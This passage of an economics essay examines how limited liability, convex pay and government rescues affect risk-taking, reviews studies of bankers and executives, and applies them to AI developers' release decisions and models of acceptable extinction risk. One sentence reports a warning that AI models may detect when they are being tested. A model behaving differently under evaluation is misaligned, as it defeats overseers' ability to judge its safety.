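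Shavell finds that negligence therefore preserves more of the incentive to take care. But a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may carry on an activity that does more harm than good. Neither rule adds to the owners' loss if the accident has already left the company worthless.

Being judgment-proof does not always make a company careless. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that under strict liability some risk-averse people who could not pay for all the harm spend more on care than some who could. The founder with no savings is a similar case, since losing what little one has can hurt more than losing a small part of a large fortune. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, add that precautions can be cheap for a company that may become insolvent,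 because victims in effect pay part of the bill when money spent on precautions is no longer available to compensate them.

But the limit on losses still affects which precautions a company prefers. Owners who would lose everything in an accident have good reason to make one less likely, but no financial reason to make it less severe once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. An AI developer in this position would gain from testing that prevents its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. A system that stopped them after ten break-ins instead of a thousand might benefit the public far more, but the owners would gain nothing from it if ten were enough to bankrupt the company.

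### The value of staying in business

A company that expects large future profits has a reason to protect itself even if it has little money today. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a model of AI agents that must stop when their resources run out. Such an agent is drawn to risk because its losses are limited, but wanting to keep going makes it more cautious.

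In one example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who will leave if their satisfaction, now at 10, falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 and a 10 percent chance of taking away 20, so it adds 7 on average. A very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of adding 10 and a 5 percent chance of taking away 100, so it adds only 4.5. But the assistant cannot lose more than the 10 that remain. When it counts each loss as 10, the average becomes 8 for the moderately detailed answer and 9 for the very detailed one, so it chooses the very detailed answer if this is the last exchange.

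The assistant could also ask the user for more information, which is certain to add 1. Asking also ensures that the user stays, which matters if there are more exchanges to come. Suppose that staying in the conversation is worth *F*, whichever option the assistant takes now. Asking is then worth 1 + *F*, and the very detailed answer is worth 9 + 0.95*F*, so the assistant should ask if *F* is above 160.

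Owners face a similar choice. In the release example, the company's value of 100 already includes the profits investors expect, so a company with better prospects would have more to lose in an accident. A company about to run out of cash is more like the assistant in its last exchange. Its owners may release a dangerous model because they expect to lose the company anyway if they wait.

### Venture funding

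An investor in a young company can lose only the money they put in, but may get it back many times over. Suppose a venture fund invests 5 in each of 20 companies. A company that follows a steady plan returns 1.5 times the investment. One that follows a bold plan has a 10 percent chance of returning 20 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, so it returns twice the investment on average.

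| Plan followed by all 20 companies | Fund receives on average | Chance that a given company fails | Chance that the fund loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Bold | 200 | 90% | 12% |

The last figure assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. The fund will probably prefer the bold plan, while a founder with everything in one company would probably prefer the steady one. The bargain between investors and founders that Broughman and Wansley describe narrows this difference by putting a floor under the founder's losses too. A venture fund's managers often have a further floor, because they typically receive about a fifth of the fund's profits but repay none of its losses.

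Jensen and Meckling point out that limited liability shifts the underlying risk to someone else rather than removing it. If one of the fund's companies caused 1,000 of harm to outsiders, the fund would still lose only 5.

When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited investors' gains as well, announcing that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. It dropped such caps when it reorganized in 2025. In principle, a cap makes long shots less attractive by cutting off the largest gains. But a cap of 100 times the investment would not have changed the choice between the two plans above, because the bold plan returns only 20 times.

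### Expecting a government rescue

A government that might rescue a failing company can put a floor under losses before it has spent anything. Suppose again that the chance of an accident in the release example is 40 percent, so shareholders would rather wait. If they expected a rescue to leave their shares worth 30 after an accident, the release would be worth 102 on average, and they would prefer it. They would prefer release whenever they expected a rescue to leave their shares worth more than 25.

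A founder with logarithmic utility and no savings outside the company needs a much smaller rescue. Such a founder would accept the original release, with its 10 percent chance of an accident, if they expected to keep 3 after an accident.

Governments may prefer to repay lenders and let shareholders lose everything, but this can still encourage risk. In the earlier example, a company owes 80 and must choose between projects A and B. If the lenders expect the government to make up any shortfall, they will pay the full 80 at the start whichever project the owner chooses. The owner then gets a total of 100 from A and an average of 110 from B, so the owner chooses B, and taxpayers lose 20 on average. Without the guarantee, lenders would have charged the owner for this risk.

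Possible government support for AI developers became a public controversy in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's spending on computing. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier model developers and that others would replace any that failed.

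If lenders believe statements like these, they will keep charging developers for the risks they take. But Sacks's argument is about a single company failing. It is less convincing if several developers fail together, for example because demand for AI grows more slowly than they all expected. Their lenders and suppliers would then be in trouble at the same time, and a government would find it harder not to intervene.

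## What studies of banks and company executives found

Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on bankers and on the chief executives of large listed companies, whose pay and results are public. Companies that pay their executives in options tend to have more volatile share prices, but this is weak evidence that options encourage risk-taking, because companies with risky prospects may prefer to pay in options and bolder people may choose to work at companies that do. The more informative studies use events that changed what executives stood to gain or lose for reasons unrelated to the risks their companies were about to take.

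### Bankers who could lose their household wealth

In nineteenth-century New England, how much a banker lost if his bank failed could depend on when he had married. Under the old common law, much of a wife's property became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. New state laws protected a wife's property from those creditors, but only for couples who married afterward. The president of a national bank had to own shares in it. If the bank failed, its shareholders could lose their shares and might also have to pay an amount equal to the shares' face value.

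*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 according to whether their managers had married before or after such a law. Banks whose managers had married afterward borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The study found no sign that the limit on liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk brought no visible public benefit.

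Bankers who married after a law would tend to be younger, which might itself have made them bolder, but a difference in age alone would not explain why the effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. The laws also changed only what a banker could lose, not what he could gain. This makes them a cleaner test of the effect of limiting losses than a change in shareholding, which alters both.

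A larger study, the working paper *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* by Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs, compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Some of these states made bank shareholders liable for more than their investment. The rate of distress was 29 percent higher among banks with ordinary limited liability. The result held after a comparison with nationally regulated banks, which followed the same rules on both sides of a border, to account for other possible differences between the states.

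### Larger option grants

Evidence on stock options is more divided. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, studied chief executives of the roughly 1,500 companies in a broad US share index between 1992 and 2010. They used the fact that many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time, so the timing of increases depends partly on the grant schedule.

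Some boards promise executives options of the same dollar value each year for the length of a plan, and the value jumps when a new plan begins. A board might start a new plan early for reasons related to risk, so Shue and Townsend predicted the starting date from the length of the executive's previous plan. Grants were about 15 percent larger in the years when a new plan was predicted to start.

Other boards promise the same number of options each year, so the grant becomes more valuable when the share price rises. In one of the paper's examples, 28,128 options are worth $1 million when the share price is $100. If the price rises to $120, an executive with a fixed number receives options worth $1.2 million, while one with a fixed value receives only 23,440 options, still worth $1 million. The share price depends partly on how the whole industry does, which the executive does not control,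 so Shue and Townsend compared how the two groups behaved after good and bad years for their industries.

Both methods gave similar estimates. A 10 percent larger grant raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. For a typical company, this means annual volatility rose from 29 percent to about 30 percent. In years predicted to be the first of a new plan, volatility rose only if the grant actually increased, which suggests that the options caused the rise, rather than some other event that tends to coincide with a new plan.

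However, almost half of the increase came from borrowing. A company that borrows more has more volatile shares even if its factories and products stay the same. The estimated effects on investment were too uncertain to show whether executives also chose bolder projects. New options had three to five times as much effect when they were a large fraction of all the options the executive held. This fits the theory that a large existing holding makes a risk-averse person wary of further swings in the share price.

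*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) examined what happened when companies granted fewer options. Until 2005, US accounting rules let a company record no expense for an option whose strike price equaled the current share price. A new rule, FAS 123R, required companies to record the option's fair value as an expense. This made options look more expensive without changing how they affect an executive's incentives. Options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points on average, and companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most. Yet Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies invested more cautiously, changed their financing or became less risky.

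This fits the theory poorly. Companies replaced much of the lost option pay with bonuses, shares and long-term awards, so the chief executive's wealth remained about as sensitive to the share price as before. But the convexity of executives' pay fell, and that alone should make them more careful.

Shue and Townsend give reasons to doubt that the rule provides a good test. Many of the new awards were shares that executives received only if the company met a performance target. Like an option, such an award pays nothing below the target and increasing amounts above it, so pay may have remained more convex than it looked. The rule also applied to every company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, add that companies had expected the rule for years, and that more than a hundred had begun to record the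 expense voluntarily as early as 2002.

Later work on the same rule tried to avoid these difficulties. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, compared companies that had relied heavily on options with companies that had not. They also replaced share-price volatility, which depends partly on the market, with a measure that managers control more directly. They treated each company as a collection of business lines and estimated each line's risk from the share returns of companies that operate only in that line. A company's measured risk then changes when managers open, close, expand or shrink a line.

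By this measure, risk fell by about 8 percent more at the companies that had relied on options. Their managers closed riskier lines of business and opened safer ones without significantly changing how much they invested overall. The safer lines had poorer growth prospects, so Carline and colleagues conclude that the change hurt shareholders.

Another study of the rule, *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, examined oil and gas companies, which can hedge with contracts that protect them from changes in energy prices. Companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the rule than similar companies that had not. Hedging is a deliberate choice to reduce risk, and market-wide movements are a less plausible explanation for a change in hedging than for a change in share-price volatility.

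These results make it more likely that options do encourage risk-taking, and that Hayes and colleagues missed the effect because share prices are a noisy measure, but the size of the effect remains unsettled. Carline and colleagues also list several earlier studies in which executives with more options reduced risk, or raised only the risk their companies share with the whole market. Shue and Townsend note that the volatility and borrowing of large companies stayed roughly stable while option pay changed enormously. If their estimate is right, something else must have been making executives more cautious.

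### When the job becomes safer or the company more dangerous

Managers who fear losing their jobs in a hostile takeover have a reason to keep the share price up, even at some risk. In the mid-1990s, court decisions in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, made such takeovers easier to resist. *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* (Low, 2009) found that managers responded by lowering their companies' risk by 6 percent, which made the companies less valuable.

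The reduction was concentrated at companies whose managers had weak equity incentives, especially those where the chief executive's wealth gained little from volatility. In a 2006 working paper of the same title, Low estimated that risk at those companies fell by more than 10 percent. This evidence suggests that executives prefer more safety than shareholders want, and that convex pay partly offsets that preference. But the pay was not randomly assigned. Boards had chosen it before the court decisions, and companies that gave their chief executives little equity may have been more cautious in other ways.

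Takeover protection changed executives' job security, whereas Gormley and colleagues studied a sudden increase in the danger facing the company. Scientists sometimes discover that a chemical already used in many workplaces causes cancer. A company whose workers have handled it then faces possible lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and new regulation. They cite an earlier estimate that the typical liability was about 5 percent of a company's assets, enough to make financial distress 30 times as likely at the median company affected.

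The discovery comes as a surprise, so neither the board nor the executive can have chosen the existing pay contract in anticipation of it. This let Gormley and colleagues compare how executives with different contracts reacted to the same kind of news over the next three years. The average company borrowed less and bought cash-rich businesses in other industries. Companies whose chief executives had more convex pay made smaller cuts to borrowing and research, bought fewer such businesses, and built up less cash. Share-price variance rose at the affected companies, and the rise was about 50% larger where the convexity of the chief executive's pay was one standard deviation above average.

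The setting also shows why simple comparisons between pay and risk can mislead. After a discovery, boards quickly changed their new grants so that executives' wealth depended less on the share price, and executives exercised more of their existing options. A researcher who looked only at pay and risk a few years later could not separate the effect of pay on risk from the effect of risk on pay.

An AI developer might face something similar if researchers discovered a dangerous ability in a model that thousands of customers already used. Going by the carcinogen study, executives with convex pay would do less to prepare their company financially for the lawsuits. But the study measured debt, cash, acquisitions and research spending, not whether those executives were slower to protect the workers still handling the chemical, which is closer to withdrawing or repairing the model.

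### Owners with many other investments

An owner with most of their wealth in one company should be more careful with that company than an owner with stakes in fifty. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011) tested this in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*. They used ownership records from across Europe to reconstruct the portfolios of large shareholders in private and listed companies. Some of these shareholders had spread their wealth widely, and others hardly at all.

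Companies controlled by diversified shareholders made riskier investments. Private companies have no share price, so the researchers measured risk by how much profits varied relative to assets. This is an advantage here, because profits depend less on investors' moods and the direction of the market than share prices do.

However, investors with many holdings may seek out companies that already take more risks, rather than cause the companies they own to take them. No event like the change in marriage law made some owners diversify and not others, so this result is weaker evidence of causation than the New England study. It does agree with the earlier calculation, in which a founder who sells a few percent of a company becomes willing to gamble with the rest.

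Faccio and colleagues regard the caution of undiversified owners as a cost because it makes companies pass up profitable projects. Low takes the same view of cautious executives, as do Carline and colleagues. All of them judge caution by its effect on the company's value. By that standard, a reduction in risk that costs shareholders $10 and saves outsiders $100 would be a failure.

### The bank chiefs who lost fortunes in 2008

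In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that the chief executives of nearly a hundred large US banks had a lot of their own money at risk before the 2008 financial crisis. At the end of 2006, the average chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. The executives did not sell ahead of the crisis, and their holdings lost about $30 million on average. Fahlenbrach and Stulz used this evidence to argue against the view, common after the crisis, that bankers' pay was to blame because it seemed to reward profits made with risks that others would bear.

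Large holdings did not protect the banks either. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that these banks did worse. Banks that had paid more in options and cash bonuses did not do worse than others. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders, and that these risks turned out badly.

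The poor results at banks whose chief executives had invested heavily in them are less surprising given that the banks relied heavily on borrowed money. If a bank holds loans worth 100 and has borrowed 95 of that, its shareholders have the same reason to gamble with lenders' money as the owner of the indebted company considered earlier. Aligning an executive's interests with those of shareholders does nothing to protect lenders or taxpayers, and may leave them worse off.

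*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputed the argument based on executives' losses by studying Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. From 2000 until the collapse, the top five executives took out a total of about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman. At both banks this was well above the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period, so they came out ahead despite the collapse.

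Large losses at the end don't prove that a strategy was bad for the person who chose it, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth 100 and runs a bank for eight years. A cautious strategy pays a bonus of 5 a year and leaves the shares at 100. A risky one pays 20 a year but is certain to destroy the bank in the end.

| Strategy | Bonuses over eight years | Shares at the end | Total |
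|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Risky | 160 | 0 | 160 |

The executive who chooses the risky strategy loses 100 in the collapse and is still 20 better off. If the collapse were not certain, the advantage would be larger.

Bebchuk and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the executives reasoned this way. People sell shares for many ordinary reasons, such as to diversify, and the executives at both banks still held large stakes when the banks failed, which they would have sold had they expected the collapse. A study of two failed banks also cannot show whether executives at surviving banks had taken out less. Bhagat and Bolton studied the 14 largest US financial institutions in *Financial Crisis and Bank Executive Incentive Compensation* (2014). Their results mostly supported Bebchuk and colleagues against the view that the losses came from risks nobody had foreseen.

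The two sides are partly answering different questions. The chief executives kept their shares, which is good evidence that most of them did not think disaster was imminent, but weak evidence about whether they had accepted a 5 or 10 percent chance of it because the profits in the meantime were so large. The cash they had taken out shows that such a gamble could have been profitable for them, but not that anyone made it knowingly.

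*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looks at beliefs more directly, by examining the private home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked in turning mortgages into securities. If these managers had known that house prices were about to fall, they could have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more property as the boom went on. The managers showed no sign of having been more cautious than lawyers or analysts who covered other industries.

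This suggests that many people close to the risk did not see it, and better incentives might not have changed much for those who believed the loans were safe. The heads of the banks may have known more than their mid-level staff, or less. Still, the finding weakens any account of the crisis in which everyone understood the risk and took it because someone else would bear the losses.

### What carries over to AI developers

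The evidence on personal liability probably applies best to AI developers, because it concerns what a person could lose rather than how a particular kind of pay contract works. In the release example, the founder with outside savings of 10 chose to release the model, but would wait if the victims of an accident could take those savings too. The bankers who married before the new laws were in a similar position to a founder whose savings are at risk. They would have been less careful if nobody could have enforced claims against them, and an AI developer's victims would have to prove in court what caused their losses before they could collect.

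The option results are harder to apply to AI developers. Shue and Townsend estimated the effect of making an ordinary executive's option grant somewhat larger, and they warn that very large grants to undiversified, risk-averse executives could have the opposite effect. Some AI founders fit that description better than the average executive in the sample does. Shue and Townsend found that options had about twice as much effect in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

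A more basic difficulty is that nearly all of these studies measure danger to the company. Harm to outsiders, however large, would not make the share price more volatile if the owners didn't have to pay for it. Borrowing money for a data center would make a developer's shares more volatile without making its models more dangerous.

Share prices are also a poor guide to rare accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would destroy it, and doubles that chance by halving its testing. Daily share prices would show no accident in 99 years out of 100 before the change, and in 98 years out of 100 after it. A researcher measuring volatility over a year or two would almost certainly miss the difference. *Swinging for the fences* comes closer to the problem by separating the likelihood of extreme losses from ordinary variation in results. It links chief executives'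 options to very large gains and, more often, to very large losses, but these too are losses to the company.

The harm done by banks was also limited in a way that the harm from AI may not be, because a bank's lenders cannot lose more than they lent. In the earlier bank, shareholders had provided 5 of every 100, so they bore 5 percent of a total loss. In the release example, the owners' loss share falls from about 9 percent to about 1 percent if the external harm is ten times as large, and it keeps falling as the harm grows. The 2008 crisis did spread far beyond the banks' lenders, through lost jobs and a deep recession, but governments could repay depositors and recapitalize banks, and most economies eventually recovered. We can't infer from studies of bankers how people behave when the possible harm includes deaths, which no later payment can reverse.

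## When the loss would fall on everyone, the developer included

A common reassurance about AI is that its developers live in the same world as everyone else. Unlike a bank's shareholders, who could leave losses to lenders and taxpayers, a developer would not escape human extinction. The argument's premises are that a catastrophe would destroy everything the developer has, including their life, and that the developer knows this. Its conclusion is that the developer's interests match society's, so any release too dangerous for the public would also be too dangerous for the developer.

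### Whether developers would lose everything, and know it

The first premise holds for sudden extinction but not for every catastrophe. If a terrorist used an AI model to engineer a pandemic that killed one person in ten, a founder with money and early warning might be safer than most people. The premise can also fail if the catastrophe comes late enough. AI Impacts notes that in many scenarios, decades or more pass between the decisions that create the danger and the catastrophe. A 60-year-old founder who expects a disaster in forty years will collect the gains now and probably die before it happens.

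Developers know that there is a danger, but they disagree about its size. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which covers severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems as well as threats to human existence. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing humans within a decade above 10 percent.

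A developer can know that AI in general is dangerous without knowing whether its next model is. Reuters quotes Anthropic's warning that models may detect when the company is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. Developers may discover some unexpected abilities only after a released model has caused a serious incident.

The people who make these decisions may also underestimate the danger more often than others do. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone is less likely to start or stay at an AI company. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the developer believes it is 0.5 percent, fear of death will restrain them only a tenth as much as it should.

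### One life and everyone's

A developer who would certainly die in a catastrophe, and who judges the odds correctly, may still want a release that most people would refuse. AI Impacts argues that anyone who risks extinction for private gain will take more risk than is best for society, because most of the harm would fall on others. In one of its examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. This person is concerned that giving work and money to AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, but still chooses the AI lawyer to save $9,900, because one client makes little difference.

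Jones (2025) explains in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, a person would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Suppose a successful release would be worth $100,000 to each ordinary person, through better medicine and cheaper goods. Each would accept a risk of extinction of just under 1 percent. A developer's employee who would also gain $300,000 from their shares would accept just under 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, ordinary people would oppose the release, but the employee would support it despite the risk to their own life.

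Private and social interests differ when a developer's share of the gain is larger than their share of the loss, as it is when they own stock in the company. The employee bears about one eight-billionth of the loss. If they also received one eight-billionth of the gain, their threshold would be the same as everyone else's, and a completely selfish developer would make the choice that suited the average person. The number of people at risk therefore does not create this disagreement by itself.

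A little altruism could close the gap. Suppose the employee gives each other person's interests a billionth of the weight of their own. The interests of eight billion other people then count for eight times as much as the employee's, and the risk the employee will accept falls from just under 4 percent to 1.3 percent.

But few people's concern for others adds up in this way. Even the person described earlier, who would deploy the largest model to date, cares far more about humanity's future than most people seem to. AI Impacts adds that people commonly give future strangers much less weight than their present selves, and that many say they don't care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

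Altruism doesn't always favor waiting either. An altruist weighs the benefits to others as well as the danger, so one who expects AI to cure cancer may be in more of a hurry than a selfish person. An altruist who underestimates the danger tenfold can also do as much harm as someone who doesn't care.

### The risk that a fully responsible agent would accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much danger a decision-maker should accept in return for economic growth. This decision-maker gives everyone's life and everyone's gains equal weight, so the calculation includes the whole loss.

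In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gained from growth, so the first year is worth the risk.

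As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their satisfaction, so they would give up more of it to stay alive. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of death, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk is then as bad as losing 10 percent of a year's consumption, which cancels the gain from growth.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the satisfaction from extra consumption falls. It falls slowly with logarithmic utility, which was also assumed earlier for the founder with everything in the company. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times as much. That takes 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is about one in three.

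Now suppose satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Satisfaction is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. A year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times a year's consumption, and this multiple reaches ten when *c* is 1.57. In this case, people should use the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

The answer also depends on how large the risk is. At 2 percent a year, the risk costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, so under either assumption people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both the 1 percent and 2 percent figures for illustration.

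His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds, after which the danger is over. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that the decision-maker should accept for three different payoffs from success.

| Satisfaction from consumption *c* | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
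|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A constant minus 1/*c* | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A constant minus 1/(2*c*²) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth may not justify much danger. In the second row, it would raise satisfaction from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise have stayed at 6 forever, they should accept a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway once Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk is half as large, or 7.1 percent.

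Even the cautious figures would alarm many people. A 4.9 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to nearly 400 million expected deaths, and the person who accepts it in this model has no private interest in the matter. Jones points out that, in the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

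The same formula suggests that a very rich founder has little to gain from the growth alone. Under the second row's assumption about satisfaction, a founder who consumes 100 times as much as the average American would value a year of life at 699 times their own annual consumption. For growth of 10 percent, they would accept a yearly danger of only 0.014 percent, compared with about 1.7 percent for the average American. With logarithmic utility, they would accept 0.9 percent. The reassurance has some force here, since people who can already buy almost anything should be reluctant to die for more money. A founder who goes ahead despite a danger of several percent probably wants something else, such as fame, influence over the technology or a longer life.

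### The prospect of longer lives

Longer life changes Jones's results much more than greater wealth does. In the last column of the table, AI halves the death rate, so people can expect to live 200 years instead of 100. The cautious decision-maker in the second row should then accept a 29 percent risk of extinction. Satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, but each extra year of life counts in full against the years lost to extinction.

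Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

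which holds as long as *p* is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, waiting is often better when the danger is high and safety research is reducing it, though usually for less than ten years. In many cases, he favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

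The calculation also shows that people who would all die together can still have different interests, because an elderly founder has fewer years to lose than a young customer. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent.

A person who cares about their own survival rather than humanity's can also launch too early. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching an advanced system with the danger that something else might kill us while we wait. Suppose safety work reduces the danger of a launch by a tenth each year, and humanity otherwise faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, the developer should wait until the danger of launching has fallen to about 1 percent, because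 another year's work would then remove only about 0.1 percentage points of danger, which is about as much as another year of waiting would add.

A selfish person must also consider their risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer, car crashes and old age. If that risk is 1 percent a year, and they expect a successful launch to protect them from it, they should launch when the danger is still about 9 percent, risking everyone's life to get that protection sooner.

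Many people's choices don't follow this logic. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" under present circumstances, even though, by the life-expectancy calculation, at 58 he has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They consider what a planner acting for humanity should do if AI might take over the world's important decisions. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might prefer not to build such AI at all if some danger remained. This result reverses only if satisfaction can grow without limit, as with logarithmic utility.

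Concern for future generations doesn't settle the disagreement, because in Jones's model it can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI offers unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what the decision-maker values. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

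### Paying to reduce the danger

Jones (2025) estimates how much society should spend on safety, assuming that somebody will develop advanced AI anyway. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output in response to Covid-19, which posed a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. For AI, he starts by assuming a 1 percent risk of extinction, which is lower than the median estimate of 5 or 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers he cites. If spending could halve this risk, his central estimate is that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety for ten years. In most of the cases he examines, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if people care only about their own lives. He told Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that the right amount is far more than we spend now.

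A developer that pays for safety work protects everyone but receives only a tiny part of the benefit. It may therefore decline to pay even when selfish people would gain a lot from the work, contrary to what the reassurance seems to imply. Suppose a $1 billion program would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each person, or about $340 billion to Americans alone. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi, so their own survival accounts for $5.3 million of the benefit. Valuing the lives of the seven founders at $1 billion each would add less than $1 million, so a company that counted only the lives of its own people would turn the program down.

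Developers do spend money on safety, so they must have other reasons to do so, such as conscience, reputation or customers' demands. Reuters notes that Anthropic's filing does not disclose how much it spends on safety, though the company has said that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

### Why a share price gives little warning

If a founder's shares lost value as extinction became more likely, the founder would lose money before anything happened. But nobody can collect on any investment after extinction, including shares. Consider a share that will pay 150 in a year and a bond that will pay 100. For simplicity, suppose investors care only about the average payoff and don't mind waiting a year for it.

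| Danger during the year | Price of the share | Price of the bond | Share price relative to bond price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 10% chance that the company fails | 135 | 100 | 1.35 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 135 | 90 | 1.5 |

Investors prefer the bond if the company might fail, unless the share becomes cheaper. If everyone might die, both investments are worth 10 percent less than money spent today, so investors have no reason to move from one to the other. Selling the share also doesn't make the seller any safer.

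The share price can rise even when the risk of extinction increases. Suppose a release would increase the share's payoff from 150 to 200 if humanity survives, but also raise the chance of extinction from zero to 10 percent. The share price would rise from 150 to 180. The shareholder would be richer on the day of the announcement, even though the release made their death more likely.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirized the problem shortly before the contents of Anthropic's prospectus became public. In a mock list of risk factors, it invites investors to analyze the "terminal value" of the company's assets, then adds that no one should have the word "terminal" in mind. In finance, terminal value means the value of all profits after the years an analyst forecasts in detail, and it often makes up most of a young company's value. An analyst could reduce it to allow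 for extinction, but to be consistent would have to make the same reduction for a supermarket chain, whose profits would end too.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) shows how the risk of extinction could still affect the price of AI shares more than that of other shares. In this model, a sudden advance in AI either ends humanity or makes AI companies much more valuable while ordinary households lose income. Investors pay extra for AI shares because the shares would do well when households needed the money. The more likely the advance is to end in extinction, the less that protection is worth, so the price gap between AI shares and other shares narrows. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and in the preface Chen points out errors in it, so the result is best read as an illustration.

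In the table, the danger of extinction lowers the price of the bond. A bond that costs 90 and pays 100 has an interest rate of 11 percent. The rate is this high because people who may not be alive next year need a large reward for saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in an online post that 30- to 50-year interest rates, adjusted for inflation, were low. They concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the world in that time, or markets were badly wrong. High rates would not have shown whether investors expected extinction or great wealth, because people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save.

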